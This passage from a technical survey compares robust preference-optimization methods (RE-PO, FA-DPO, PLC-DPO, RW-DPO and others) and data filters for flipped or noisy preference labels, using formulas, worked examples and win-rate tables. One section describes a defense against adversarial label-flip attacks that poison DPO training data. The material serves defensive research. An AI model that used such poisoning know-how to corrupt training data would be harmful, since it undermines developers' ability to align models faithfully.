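CompassDPO led at every flip rate, but its lead over DPO in win rate was larger without added flips (15.7 points) than at 30% (13.3 points). DPO's win rate had little room to fall, since the untuned model already won 40.2%. The share of unsafe responses is better evidence of robustness, as it rose by 9 points for CompassDPO, 12 for DPO and 15 for Dr. DPO. Most of CompassDPO's benefit was still present without added flips.

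Both limits lowered performance when Liu and colleagues made them too strong. They attribute the drop from too large a mixing budget to the method treating near-ties and difficult pairs as conflicts. Shrinking the high losses too strongly hurt performance because some of those losses came from informative pairs.

### Correct labels that the model has not learned yet

A correct label on a pair that the model ranks wrongly can have the same margin as a flipped label on a pair that it ranks correctly, and a loss that depends only on the margin treats the two alike. Suppose a model has learned that detailed answers are better, but a few labels correctly favor a short refusal. If the margin on one of these pairs is −4 and only that pair's label affects it, small gradient steps take 6 times as long to bring the margin back to zero with the sigmoid loss as with DPO, when the losses are scaled to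 have equal gradients at zero margin. ROPO's loss takes 3 times as long as DPO, and Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 2$ takes about 43 times as long. With the ramp loss, the margin never reaches zero.

In DPO every margin is zero at the first step, whatever the starting model prefers, so its preferences do not directly determine which pairs the loss discounts. Margins develop first for patterns that many labels share and that the model can already represent, and the loss then discounts exceptions to those patterns. A separate reward model initialized from an earlier one may begin with large margins and keep the earlier model's mistakes.

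Shared annotator errors make this worse. In the earlier example, where annotators favored longer answers, the logistic loss produced a margin of 0.3 in favor of the longer, worse answer. A symmetric loss pushes that margin up without limit and reduces the influence of the 43% of votes that were right.

The flip experiments seldom reveal this weakness because they reverse labels at random and report averages over all prompts. Accuracy on rare but correct exceptions could fall sharply with little effect on the average. A more direct test would add carefully checked exceptions to a common pattern and measure the model's accuracy on them separately.

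One way to avoid this weakness is to limit a pair's influence without using the model's margins. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) does this to defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. When the policy is linear in fixed features, flipping a pair's label changes the pair's gradient by an amount that depends only on the distance between the two responses' features. The method removes the $K$ pairs with the largest distances before training, regardless of their labels. Its worst-case guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the number of flips, and a larger $K$ discards more clean data.

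They trained such a policy on 160,000 pairs from SHP and flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest differences. Removing those pairs cut the policy's divergence from one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the method's best case, because the attack targeted the pairs that the method removes. When the attacker instead chose flips to steer the policy toward a particular target, removing pairs lowered the divergence by only 9% compared with using only a penalty on distance from the reference model. In tests on three datasets with smaller shares of flipped labels, losing clean data sometimes did more harm than the attack.

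## Estimating the reliability of each pair during training

A bounded loss gives the same pull to every pair with the same margin. Several newer methods instead estimate how far to trust each label, and they revise the estimate as the model learns. Most of them extend the mixture likelihood. Write $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the model gives to a label and $w$ for the label's reliability, the chance that it reports the underlying preference correctly. The label then has probability $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$ and pulls on the margin with strength

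$$\frac{(2w-1)\,p(1-p)}{wp+(1-w)(1-p)}.$$

A pair with reliability $w=1$ gets the ordinary DPO pull of $1-p$. At $w=\tfrac12$ the pull is zero, so training ignores the pair. At $w=0$ it is $-p$, and training moves toward the opposite label. Most pairs have only one label, so the data can't determine a separate $w$ for each pair. For a given model, the best fit would set $w=1$ for labels the model favors and $w=0$ for labels it contradicts, so training would follow the model instead of the labels wherever the two disagree. Each method therefore needs an assumption that prevents this.

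### Reliability shared among labels

One such assumption is that labels from the same annotator are equally reliable. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, alternate between two steps, as older methods for crowdsourced labels do. The first step computes the posterior probability that label $i$, from annotator $k$, is correct:

$$q_i = \frac{w_k\,p_i}{w_k\,p_i + (1-w_k)(1-p_i)}.$$

The second step trains the model on $q_i\,\ell(m_i) + (1-q_i)\,\ell(-m_i)$ and resets $w_k$ to the average $q_i$ over annotator $k$'s labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues do both on each small batch and keep a running average of $w_k$.

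Suppose two annotators, one 90% reliable and the other 60%, each label a pair whose margin is −1. The first label has a 77% chance of being correct, and its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.50. The second has a 36% chance of being correct and a gradient of magnitude 0.09. Under plain DPO, the magnitude would be 0.73 for both.

With the DPO loss, a low $q_i$ cannot turn training toward the opposite preference if the annotator is right more than half the time, although Cao and colleagues write that a low $q_i$ has this effect. The net gradient weight toward the labeled preference is $q_i - p_i$, which is positive whenever $w_k$ is above one half. With DPO, the method therefore amounts to the mixture likelihood with a flip rate fitted to each annotator. Their proof that the updates recover the true reliabilities assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true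 preferences.

The method also cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with a different standard. In the earlier example, seven raters always pick the brief answer and three always pick the detailed one. If length decided every pair, the best fit would give the seven a reliability of 1 and the three a reliability of 0, and count the three raters' votes as votes for brevity. On a dataset with one source of labels, such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, the method fits only one reliability. *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) reports win-rate gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral and Llama 3 models.

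FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, shares reliability among pairs that look alike. It sets $w = 1-\varepsilon(x)$ and predicts the flip probability with a logistic regression,

$$\varepsilon(x) = \sigma\big(\omega\cdot h(x) + \omega_0\big),$$

where $h(x)$ holds six features of the pair. These are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities and of their DPO scores. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the regression weights $\omega$ and updating the policy. A predicted flip probability above one half reverses the label.

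All six features stay the same if the two responses swap places, so a vote for the longer response gets the same flip probability as a vote for the shorter one. The regression can learn that raters make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that they favor the longer response, which is the more damaging error. The two proofs behind FA-DPO also each assume what the other is meant to show. One shows that the policy comes out right if the flip probabilities are right, and the other shows that the flip probabilities converge if the policy is right.

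Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on labels they had reversed using a randomly initialized logistic model, which took the same kind of features as FA-DPO. They reversed a label whenever that model's flip probability reached 0.8, so two pairs with identical features were either both reversed or both left alone. To create some mismatch, they gave FA-DPO only the length features. On Golden HH with 40% of labels reversed, a one-billion-parameter model ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly with FA-DPO and 58.6% with DPO. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4o as judge, was 68.5% for FA-DPO and 56.1% for DPO. These gains are large, but FA-DPO's regression could largely represent the pattern of flips, so the test is close to a best case.

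With 20% of the labels flipped on Golden HH, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0% under one training schedule.

### A separate estimate for each pair

Bukharin and colleagues gave every pair its own correction in R3M (2024). As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the margin and charges for its size. The loss on a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \delta_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m_i\right).$$

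When the best shift is substituted into the loss, the pull of a label becomes the smaller of $\sigma(-m_i)$ and $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, pairs with margins above −0.85 train as in DPO, and a pair at −4 pulls with strength 0.70 instead of 0.98. The shift can weaken a label's pull but never removes or reverses it. The resulting loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem about random flips and linear models still covers it. R3M's guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so their share must shrink toward zero.

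PLC-DPO sorts pairs into three states. Cho and colleagues first standardize each margin by the running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins, so that $z = (m-\mu)/s$. They then compute a score for each state:

$$\text{clean: } \log\pi_c + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{flipped: } \log\pi_f - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tied: } \log\pi_t - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

The constants $\pi$ are starting weights, and a softmax turns the scores into shares $q_c$, $q_f$ and $q_t$ that add up to one. The corrected loss is

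$$q_c\,\ell(m) + q_f\,\ell(-m) + q_t\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big),$$

whose last term draws the margin toward zero. The final loss mixes this with ordinary DPO. The corrected part gets a weight of up to 0.85 in the default settings, and less when no state clearly dominates. For the first 7% of training, the method uses DPO alone.

PLC-DPO can treat a label as flipped even when the model gives it a probability above 50%, because $z$ measures distance from the average margin. Suppose the average margin is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a margin of 0.5. The model gives this pair's label a 62% probability, but $z$ is −1. With the default temperatures (0.55 and 1.15) and equal starting weights, the shares are 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied. PLC-DPO therefore lowers the margin with strength 0.36, whereas DPO would raise it with strength 0.38.

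With equal starting weights, the tied state can never have the largest share either, because its score before the starting weight is applied is at most zero and one of the other two scores is at least zero. The tied state seems to contribute little in Cho and colleagues' experiment. They replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, then scored the set with a model trained on the original data. The average tied share was 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on the other pairs. The flipped share separated the two groups slightly better than the tied share did. PLC-DPO trained on such data still won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same pairs, averaged over three sets of prompts.

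RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues released in October 2026, goes back to the reliability $w_i$ in the mixture likelihood and adds a price for lowering it. The price applies to $-\log w_i$. It starts at a rate $\lambda$ and falls steadily to zero when $w_i$ reaches a chosen saturation weight, so complete distrust has a finite cost. For each pair the method computes

$$t_i = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m_i}{2\hat s}\right), \qquad \lambda_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \lambda + \frac{\log w_i}{a}\right),$$

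where $\hat s$ is a median-based estimate of the spread of the margins and $a$ sets how fast the price falls. The new weight is

$$w_i \leftarrow 1 \ \text{ if } t_i \ge 0, \qquad\text{and otherwise}\qquad w_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda_i\,(1-t_i)}{2\,|t_i|\,(1+\lambda_i)}\right).$$

Luo and colleagues divide by the spread but do not subtract the mean. A pair loses weight only when the model ranks its responses opposite to the label by more than a threshold $c$, measured in units of $\hat s$. This threshold determines $\lambda = e^c - 1$.

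### One pair through RW-DPO

In their language-model runs, Luo and colleagues set the cut to 0.85 and the saturation weight to 0.005, which gives $\lambda = 1.34$ and $a = 3.96$. Take a pair with a margin of −0.4 when the spread is 0.2. The pair lies two units on the wrong side of zero, well past the cut, and $t$ is −0.76. Its weight starts at 1, so $\lambda_i$ is 1.34 and the first update gives

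$$w = \frac{1.34\times1.76}{2\times0.76\times2.34} \approx 0.66.$$

The lower weight reduces $\lambda_i$ to 1.24, and the next update gives 0.64. If the saturation weight were 0.3 instead, the price would fall much faster:

| Update | Weight, saturation at 0.005 | Weight, saturation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
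| 5 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0 |

A weight of 0.64 indicates more than mild distrust, because a weight of one half already gives a pair no influence. The policy update uses the original margin of −0.4, and the pair's pull drops from 0.60 under DPO to 0.14. In the last column the label is reversed, and the pair pulls in the opposite direction with strength 0.40.

Reversing the label on this pair improves the log-likelihood by 2, measured on the standardized margin, but the total penalty for a reversal is 0.8 with saturation at 0.3 and 3.5 with saturation at 0.005. In the second setting, the updates stop at a weight of about 0.54, so they never reverse a label, however strongly the model contradicts it. The version that Luo and colleagues ran on a language model therefore only reduces the influence of suspect labels. They chose this because a language model's margins identify flipped labels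 much less clearly than the margins in their simulations.

### Win rates under added flips

Cho and colleagues compared several of these methods on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for one pass over the data and compared it with a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, judged the responses to the 80 Vicuna benchmark prompts. A win rate of 50% means that the model matched clean-label DPO despite the flips.

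| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

Each figure comes from a single training run and, with 80 prompts, has a standard error of about 5 to 6 points. PLC-DPO's 5-point lead over ROPO at 30% flips is therefore weak evidence that it is better, but its lead over rDPO and Dr. DPO is much too large to be chance. Win rates on this benchmark also vary considerably between training runs. Over three random seeds without added flips, the standard deviation of the win rate on the Vicuna prompts was 7.0 points for PLC-DPO and 7.8 for DPO.

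The rDPO row may not test the debiased loss, because for this baseline Cho and colleagues cite a paper on separating length from quality in DPO instead of the one by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. The comparison also omits plain DPO trained on the flipped labels.

Luo and colleagues fill both gaps. They used the same base model, judge and evaluation code, but trained on 19,852 pairs for two passes, ran three seeds and tested on 2,000 prompts. They gave rDPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. The opponent was again DPO on clean labels:

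| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | not run | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two per-pair methods are indistinguishable here, and neither gets worse as the flip rate rises. This resistance appeared only in the second pass. After one pass, against the same two-pass opponent, RW-DPO fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%, and PLC-DPO fell from 44.8% to 32.6%. Both still scored higher than one-pass DPO, which fell from 33.6% to 26.4%.

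Cho and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two other preference collections, Nectar and ORPO-mix, after flipping 30% of the labels. PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix against DPO trained on the same flipped labels, and ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. Without added flips, PLC-DPO only matched DPO on these collections, and ROPO's win rate on Nectar was 25.9%. Dropping a fixed fifth of the data, as ROPO does, may hurt performance when few of the labels are wrong.

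### Where the corrections land

Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether the methods identified them. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30–31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. At a 30% flip rate, half of the pairs it flagged were correctly labeled according to the original dataset, and about 26% of the pairs that kept their full weight were flipped. If RW-DPO worked only by removing flips, its win rate should have been near 37%, about what DPO would score at a 26% flip rate, but it was 55%.

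PLC-DPO's corrections were no better than random at targeting flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues recomputed its three shares from the final model and found that flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction, matching the three flip rates, as they would if the method chose pairs at random. PLC-DPO still had a win rate of 54.0%, compared with 34.5% for DPO.

The win rates must therefore come largely from something other than finding the wrong labels. Both methods may help because they weaken or reverse the influence of low-margin pairs whether or not their labels are flipped, as a bounded loss does. In an ablation by Cho and colleagues, reversing labels helped even on data without added flips, which is consistent with this explanation. Averaged over four sets of prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate was 59.0%, compared with 51.6% without the flipped state and 53.4% for a version that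 only reduced the influence of uncertain pairs.

The methods that produced better responses did not rank pairs more accurately. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of clean held-out pairs correctly and PLC-DPO 61.0%, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for label smoothing. A developer who chose among these methods by preference accuracy would have picked label smoothing, which had the lowest win rate.

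The methods find flips far more easily in simulations, where the margins come from a correctly specified linear model. When Luo and colleagues flipped only labels on lopsided pairs, with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, PLC-DPO flagged 99% and 15%, and a penalized shift like R3M's flagged 99% and 35%. Random flips leave less room for improvement because many fall on close pairs, where one label isn't enough to detect a flip. With random flips, RW-DPO, which estimates a weight for each pair, had an estimation error of 0.381, barely below the 0.385 of the mixture likelihood, which estimates a single flip rate.

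### The model as judge of its own labels

These methods all use the model being trained to decide which labels to trust, so training can reinforce an early mistake, as in the earlier example of annotators who favor length. Luo and colleagues note that a fixed threshold on raw margins would flag an increasing share of the data as the margins grow, so they divide by the spread.

The mixture likelihood is the same for a model that treats every label as correct and for a model with the opposite ranking that treats every label as wrong. In RW-DPO, only the penalty on low weights and the initial run of plain DPO favor the first solution.

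In the first of several checks for self-confirmation, Cho and colleagues tested whether the flipped share $q_f$ was higher for labels they had reversed at random. With 20% of labels reversed, it averaged 0.473 on the reversed pairs and 0.197 on the rest. Its AUROC, the chance that a random reversed pair scores higher than a random untouched one, was 0.731, where guessing would give 0.5. This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that the corrections fall at random, but a difference in timing may explain it. Cho and colleagues accumulated the shares during training, while Luo and colleagues computed them from a final model that had already seen every label twice.

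The method did much worse when Cho and colleagues reversed the labels of pairs they call hard. At a 5% flip rate the AUROC was 0.293, meaning the method generally rated reversed labels as less likely to be flipped than untouched ones. Yet it rated "flipped" as the most likely state for 26% of all pairs. The AUROC rose to 0.493 at 20% flips and 0.592 at 30%. Cho and colleagues describe the AUROC as a soft diagnostic because the untouched pairs contain natural errors.

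In a second check, they extended the initial warm-up with plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.734, and the average win rate over three sets of prompts rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. These results make it unlikely that random early errors drive the corrections. But if the labels share a bias, a longer warm-up on them would only teach the model that bias more thoroughly.

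The remaining check used 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs without added flips. On these pairs, $q_f$ predicted which labels an independent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, would contradict, with an AUROC of 0.779. The same model also judged the win rates in both sets of flip experiments. If it overrates some style and PLC-DPO shares that error, both the AUROC and PLC-DPO's win rates would be inflated.

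PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO shrank when Cho and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of the reward model. They compared responses from seven-billion-parameter models trained without added flips. On the Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 76.9% to 61.3%. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's win rate was 56.8% and ROPO's was 56.5%. Nobody has yet repeated the flip experiments with this kind of judge.

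None of these checks covers errors that the model can learn from the labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which flipped labels pull DPO toward a wrong preference and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO solution, stays near that preference. They also simulated annotators who err more often on pairs with a particular feature unrelated to quality. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the learned preference direction was off by 34 degrees for DPO and 32 degrees for RW-DPO, the smallest error of any method. Training on the correct labels gave an error of 9 degrees. At a 40% flip rate, no method did better than DPO, which was off by 58 degrees.

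## Whether filtering disputed pairs removes noise or useful examples

Methods that estimate each pair's reliability revise the estimate throughout training, but a developer can instead remove suspect pairs once, before training. A small-margin filter drops pairs that a scoring model gives a margin near zero. A contradiction filter drops pairs in which the model scores the rejected response clearly above the chosen one. A disagreement filter drops the pairs on which several reward models' margins differ most. Only the contradiction filter uses the label, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of a margin but not its size or its spread across models.

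The filters can disagree completely about a pair. Wang and colleagues list three HH-RLHF pairs with the average margin and the standard deviation across their ten reward models:

| Prompt | Average margin | Standard deviation | Filter most likely to drop the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | Contradiction |
| Setting up a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | Small-margin |
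| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | Disagreement |

In the last pair, the chosen response refuses to give the address and the rejected one supplies it. The label is almost certainly right, but the models' margins vary most on this pair. Across the whole dataset, the spread was stable for middling margins and grew toward both extremes, so a disagreement filter would remove many of the clearest labels along with the worst ones. Dividing the spread by the average margin would fix this, but it would then single out the running routine pair, which a small-margin filter drops anyway. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by average margin in the experiments below, so those experiments do not test disagreement as a filter.

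### The odds that a contradicted label is a flip

Suppose the model's margins equal the true reward gaps and labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$. If the model contradicts a label by a margin of size $m$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the label is a flip and not an honest minority vote:

$$\frac{P(\text{flip})}{P(\text{honest vote})} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{m}.$$

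If 20% of labels are flipped, the odds that a label is a flip are 1 to 4 when the reward model scores both responses equally. A margin of 1 against the label multiplies those odds by 2.7, so the label is a flip 40% of the time. A margin of 3 multiplies them by 20, so the label is a flip 83% of the time.

| Flip rate | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 3 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
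| 10% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 93% |
| 30% | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% | 96% |

A contradicted label is more likely to be a flip than an honest vote only when the margin exceeds $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped and 2.20 when 10% are.

Flipped labels shrink a reward model's learned margins below the true reward gaps. At 20% flips, a model with enough votes learns a margin of 1.22 for a true gap of 3. When it contradicts a label by 1.22, the label is therefore a flip 83% of the time, but the formula gives only 46% if someone enters the learned margin instead of the true gap. If the model has memorized a flipped label, its margin agrees with that label, so a filter based on the margin will miss the flip. Scoring each pair with a model that did not train on it avoids this.

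Even a perfect model cannot undo the flips by reversing every label it contradicts, because raters sometimes mean to vote for the worse response. Suppose the true gaps are 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, each for a quarter of the pairs, and 20% of labels are flipped. The model contradicts 32% of the labels, and only half of those are flips. If a developer reverses them all, every label favors the better response, but about 20% of the labels still differ from the vote the rater meant to cast, because the reversals overwrite about as many intended votes as they repair flips. Dropping only the labels contradicted at gaps of 2 or more removes 12.5% of the data. Nearly three-quarters of the dropped labels are flips, and the flip rate in the remaining data falls to about 12%.

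### Evidence on contradicted labels

The ten reward models in Wang and colleagues' ensemble gave about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs a negative average margin, although all ten had trained on those pairs. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins and on 54.4% of those with margins near zero. Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six did better than guessing, though the model trained on the top tenth was not the best of them. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths considerably improved the models trained on them.

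The sorting itself explains part of this result. Every label in the lowest tenths contradicts the ensemble, so a model trained only on those labels learns the reverse of the ensemble's ranking, and reversing the labels teaches it the ensemble's ranking. This would happen even if no labels had been flipped. If raters split 70 to 30 and a researcher collects only the minority's votes, a model trained on those votes prefers the worse response, and reversing the votes fixes it. The experiment shows that the ensemble ranks these pairs better than their labels do, at least on a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned, but it does not show how many of the labels were accidents. The 25% share of pairs with negative margins is also about what honest Bradley–Terry voting would produce on such dialogues, according to the simulated raters of Gao, Alon and Metzler.

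In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested label reversal on a language model. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label with a negative margin, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit summaries. They ran DPO on a three-billion-parameter model once with the original labels and once with the reversals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each tuned model's responses with those of the model before preference tuning. Reversal raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. The standard error is about 0.8 points with 4,000 test prompts, so the gain on the summaries may be chance.

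Their cut-off was a margin of zero, where most contradicted labels probably reflect the annotators' real preferences if flips are random. The gain on the dialogues may therefore come less from correcting flipped labels than from making every training label agree with a single scoring model, much as in the distillation experiments of Fisch and colleagues. Dropping the same pairs instead of reversing them would help distinguish the two explanations.

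Xu and colleagues used the reversed labels as the human labels in all their other experiments, which test a way of spending a small annotation budget. The method first trains a reward model on an AI judge's labels. It then reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and asks people about the next most contradicted ones. The next reward model trains on several copies of each human label and on the pairs whose margins clearly support the AI judge. On HH-RLHF, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Five rounds reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without the extra copies and the filtering. The large gain therefore came only when the method combined a few human labels with repetition and filtering by the model's own margins. These accuracies are probably too high, since a reward model had already made the "human" labels consistent.

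*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also uses outside judgment, on a much larger scale. It describes reducing a mixture of 40 million preference pairs to 26 million through human supervision and language-model judges that follow human guidance. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average over seven benchmarks. This is good evidence that a heavily curated dataset can produce strong reward models, but weaker evidence that filtering itself helps, because the earlier models' training data also differed in source and amount.

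### Difficult pairs that are not mislabeled

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that pairs with high loss are often correct but too hard for the model. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. Three random splits give three losses per pair, which they average. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the pairs with the lowest losses. On UltraFeedback they kept the easiest half, so the filter removed weakly supported labels as well as contradicted ones. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length:

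| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO, labels reversed where another reward model disagreed | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Removing half of the data helped much more than correcting labels. The size of the gain is less certain, because Gao, Li and colleagues took the plain DPO figures from an earlier paper, which may have used different training settings. In their own runs on UltraFeedback, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average across four models, as judged by a reward model. They also used results on the same AlpacaEval prompts to choose how much data to keep.

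To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of a small, high-quality dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. The result rules out most of the difficult labels being wrong, but half of them could have been. If 20% of all labels were wrong and all of those fell in the hardest 40%, reversing that group would correct half of its labels and make the other half wrong, so training would see as many wrong labels as before.

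The best share of data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao, Li and colleagues see this as evidence that larger models can learn from harder pairs. It could also be that larger models are better at separating wrong labels from correct ones. A larger model contradicts fewer correct labels, so the wrong labels are more concentrated among its highest-loss pairs, and removing fewer pairs is enough to filter them out. Under either explanation, the right share to remove depends on the model. Gao, Li and colleagues also found that a seven-billion-parameter model benefited less when its data were ranked by a three-billion-parameter model's losses than when they were ranked by its own.

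They also report that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, which they attribute to bias in the data. A loss-based filter would probably strengthen this bias, because a model that has learned to favor length assigns the highest losses to pairs whose labels correctly favor the shorter answer.

### Whose small margin

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a small-margin filter under ideal conditions. For each pair, they converted the gold model's reward gap into a Bradley–Terry probability and dropped the pair if the probability was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 1.39 and removed more than half of the pairs. They did not replace the dropped pairs.

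Training on the pairs left after filtering improved DPO at every noise rate on both tasks when the simulated raters erred mainly on close pairs. The filter did not help against random flips, which affect close pairs and pairs with a clear winner equally often. With a threshold of 0.99, it removed so much data that performance fell for every kind of noise.

These results are a best case, because the study used the same gold model to define the errors, choose the pairs to drop and judge the win rates. This setup could not have tested a contradiction filter, which would have removed every error because the study counts a label as noise exactly when it disagrees with the gold model's label.

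Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, replaced the gold model with an ordinary reward model trained on the full dataset. They dropped the pairs with the smallest margins in HH-RLHF, trained a new reward model on the rest and used it for PPO. For DPO, they filtered by the margins of a DPO model. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as judge. For the filter and for random subsets of the data, it shows the share of the data that worked best:

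| Model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (60% kept) |

The filter beat the best random subset in all four rows, by 6 to 11 points. Choosing the best of several shares of the data after the fact inflates both columns, but the advantage is too consistent to be mostly chance. Keeping less than about half of the data usually worsened the result, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

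Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater votes for the chosen response, and let $m$ be the reward gap between the two responses. Ideally the loss on a pair would weight the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$, but training uses a single label, which causes a squared error of $(1-p)^2m^2$. They average the two factors separately and conclude that large, similar gaps keep the error small. But the factors are not independent, because $p = \sigma(m)$. With this substituted, the error is zero at a tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and falls again for larger gaps. Filtering out pairs with high error would therefore keep exact ties. The formula doesn't capture the harm ties do, because both labels on a tied pair have the same loss but push the gap in opposite directions.

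Reward models trained on filtered pairs were about as accurate on held-out pairs as models trained on random subsets, but the accuracy predicted from their margins rose. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement, but without a matching rise in real accuracy it only means the models became more confident. Larger reward gaps also push a PPO policy further from its starting point, so a useful control would be to lower the divergence penalty when running PPO with the reward model trained on all pairs.

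Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion about small margins. They studied which pairs are worth paying to label. After a first round of DPO on Llama-3-8B, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and computed the margin of each of the 28 possible pairs under the current policy. They then sent one pair per prompt to a fixed reward model for labeling. Pairs with the smallest margins gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. When they chose pairs from across the whole dataset, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others lowered the win rate.

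The two findings are compatible because the margins measure different things. Gao, Alon and Metzler used the true gap, and when it is small, raters will often choose the worse response. Yang and colleagues used the policy's own margin, which is small when the policy doesn't yet clearly prefer either response. The policy's ranking matched the reward model's on about 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 61–63% of the largest-margin ones, so the small-margin labels corrected the policy more often. These labels were also always correct by the study's standard, since the reward model that assigned them also defined the truth. Human raters would often have mislabeled any of these pairs that were truly close. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated annotator may bias the findings and that they ignored differences in how hard pairs are to label.

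Lin and colleagues' margins fall between these two cases. A reward model trained on the same noisy labels gives small margins to true near-ties, but also to pairs whose difference it has not learned to distinguish, so filtering out small-margin pairs removes both kinds.

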